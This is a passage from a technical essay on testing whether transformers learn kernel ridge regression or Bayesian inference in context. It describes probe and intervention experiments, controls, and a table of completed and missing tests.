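Panwar and colleagues ran a very similar test. They trained transformers on noiseless linear functions whose coefficients were each +1 or −1. These have the same covariance as standard normal coefficients, so kernel ridge regression gives the same predictions for both. With 20-dimensional inputs, the transformer beat least squares when it had fewer than 20 examples. Its errors were close to those of a method that minimises the largest absolute coefficient, which in theory needs only about 10 examples to recover the function. With eight-dimensional inputs, its errors closely matched those of a sampled approximation to the Bayesian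 mean.

This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers perform kernel ridge regression regardless of the prior. It does not show how a network trained on Gaussian process functions works, because different training data can lead to a different algorithm.

### Changing a state inside the network

When two algorithms give identical outputs, only an experiment on the network's internal states can distinguish them. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to recover the vector Xᵀy accurately from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12, the order in which a solver might compute them. Recovery was significantly worse in control networks trained on a single fixed linear function, which never have to learn from the context. The experiment shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

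An intervention could show this, and the solver view predicts its size. Suppose the network runs preconditioned Richardson iteration for L steps, and the experimenter adds a vector δ to the stored coefficients after step t. The final prediction should change by

$$k(x_*,X)\,\big(I-\eta D^{-1}(K+\lambda I)\big)^{L-t}\,\delta$$

In the noiseless two-point example with η = 1, raising both coefficients by 1 should not affect the prediction if at least one step remains, because the next step removes the change. Raising the first coefficient and lowering the second should change the prediction by −0.47 if no steps remain, but by only −0.12 if five remain. If later layers only carry the coefficients forward, the effect should not shrink.

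The experimenter should first try this test on a network without a causal mask, because causal attention cannot run the constructed solver unchanged. Changing the state by the same amount in random directions would show how much the prediction moves in response to an arbitrary change. Cheng and colleagues' version of the solver does not store coefficients, so it needs a separate test.

### Controls

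The experimenter should train each network several times from different random weights to see whether it learns the same algorithm each time. Yan and colleagues average their revised results over five evaluation seeds with 256 sequences each, which shows how much the results depend on the test sample but not how much they depend on the initial weights.

The exact reference distribution must use the true kernel, noise level and output range. Agarwal and colleagues divide the labels in their regression task into 41 bins between −5 and 5, which they say cover more than 99.9% of the probability, but under their stated settings about 1.5% of labels fall outside this range. The network and the reference distribution must therefore treat those labels the same way, or the comparison will include an error unrelated to inference.

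Comparisons that should fail are also useful. Yan and colleagues repeated their coefficient comparison with an arc-cosine kernel, and the similarity rose at first but fell in later layers, while similarity to the correct Gaussian kernel kept rising. When they replaced the trained network with a random one and retrained the probes, the similarity stayed near zero. These controls make the match with Gaussian kernel ridge regression much more convincing than the correlation with a single kernel in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*.

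Testing on more than one distribution helps to distinguish a general algorithm from a good fit to the training data. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the finite-pool design of Raventós and colleagues to compare networks with both exact posteriors, on functions from the pool and on new ones. Kernel experiments should also vary the input distribution and include the uneven contexts on which solvers differ.

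Finally, the experimenter should fix the criteria in advance, including what distance counts as a match and which layers and heads to search. Otherwise, a search over hundreds of heads will probably find one that resembles almost any simple formula.

### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have run parts of most of these tests. The table gives the closest experiments and what still seems to be missing.

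| Test | Closest experiment | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and add labels | Liu and colleagues, with coefficients ten times larger | Adding labels, and either test on Gaussian process functions |
| Differentiate by each label | Yan and colleagues, with coefficients recovered from 200 queries | The derivatives themselves |
| Mix kernels | Müller and colleagues, compared with a sampler | An exact reference for a mixture of a few kernels |
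| Change the noise | Yan and colleagues, after training at one level | The same test after training at many levels |
| Lengthen the context | Kang and colleagues, in networks built like the solver | Ordinary transformers compared with the exact Gaussian process answer |
| Permute the examples | Panwar and colleagues, for errors on linear functions | The variance of predictions on Gaussian process functions |
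| Remove label access | Sharma and colleagues | A fully linear path for the labels and an exact reference for mixed kernels |
| Change the solver's state | Probes only, by Akyürek and colleagues and Yan and colleagues | Any intervention on the stored iterate |
| Keep the covariance, change the functions | Panwar and colleagues, with coefficients of +1 and −1 | Telegraph signals or other non-Gaussian functions with a distance-based kernel |

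Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Yan and colleagues trained each of their transformers on a single graphics card.
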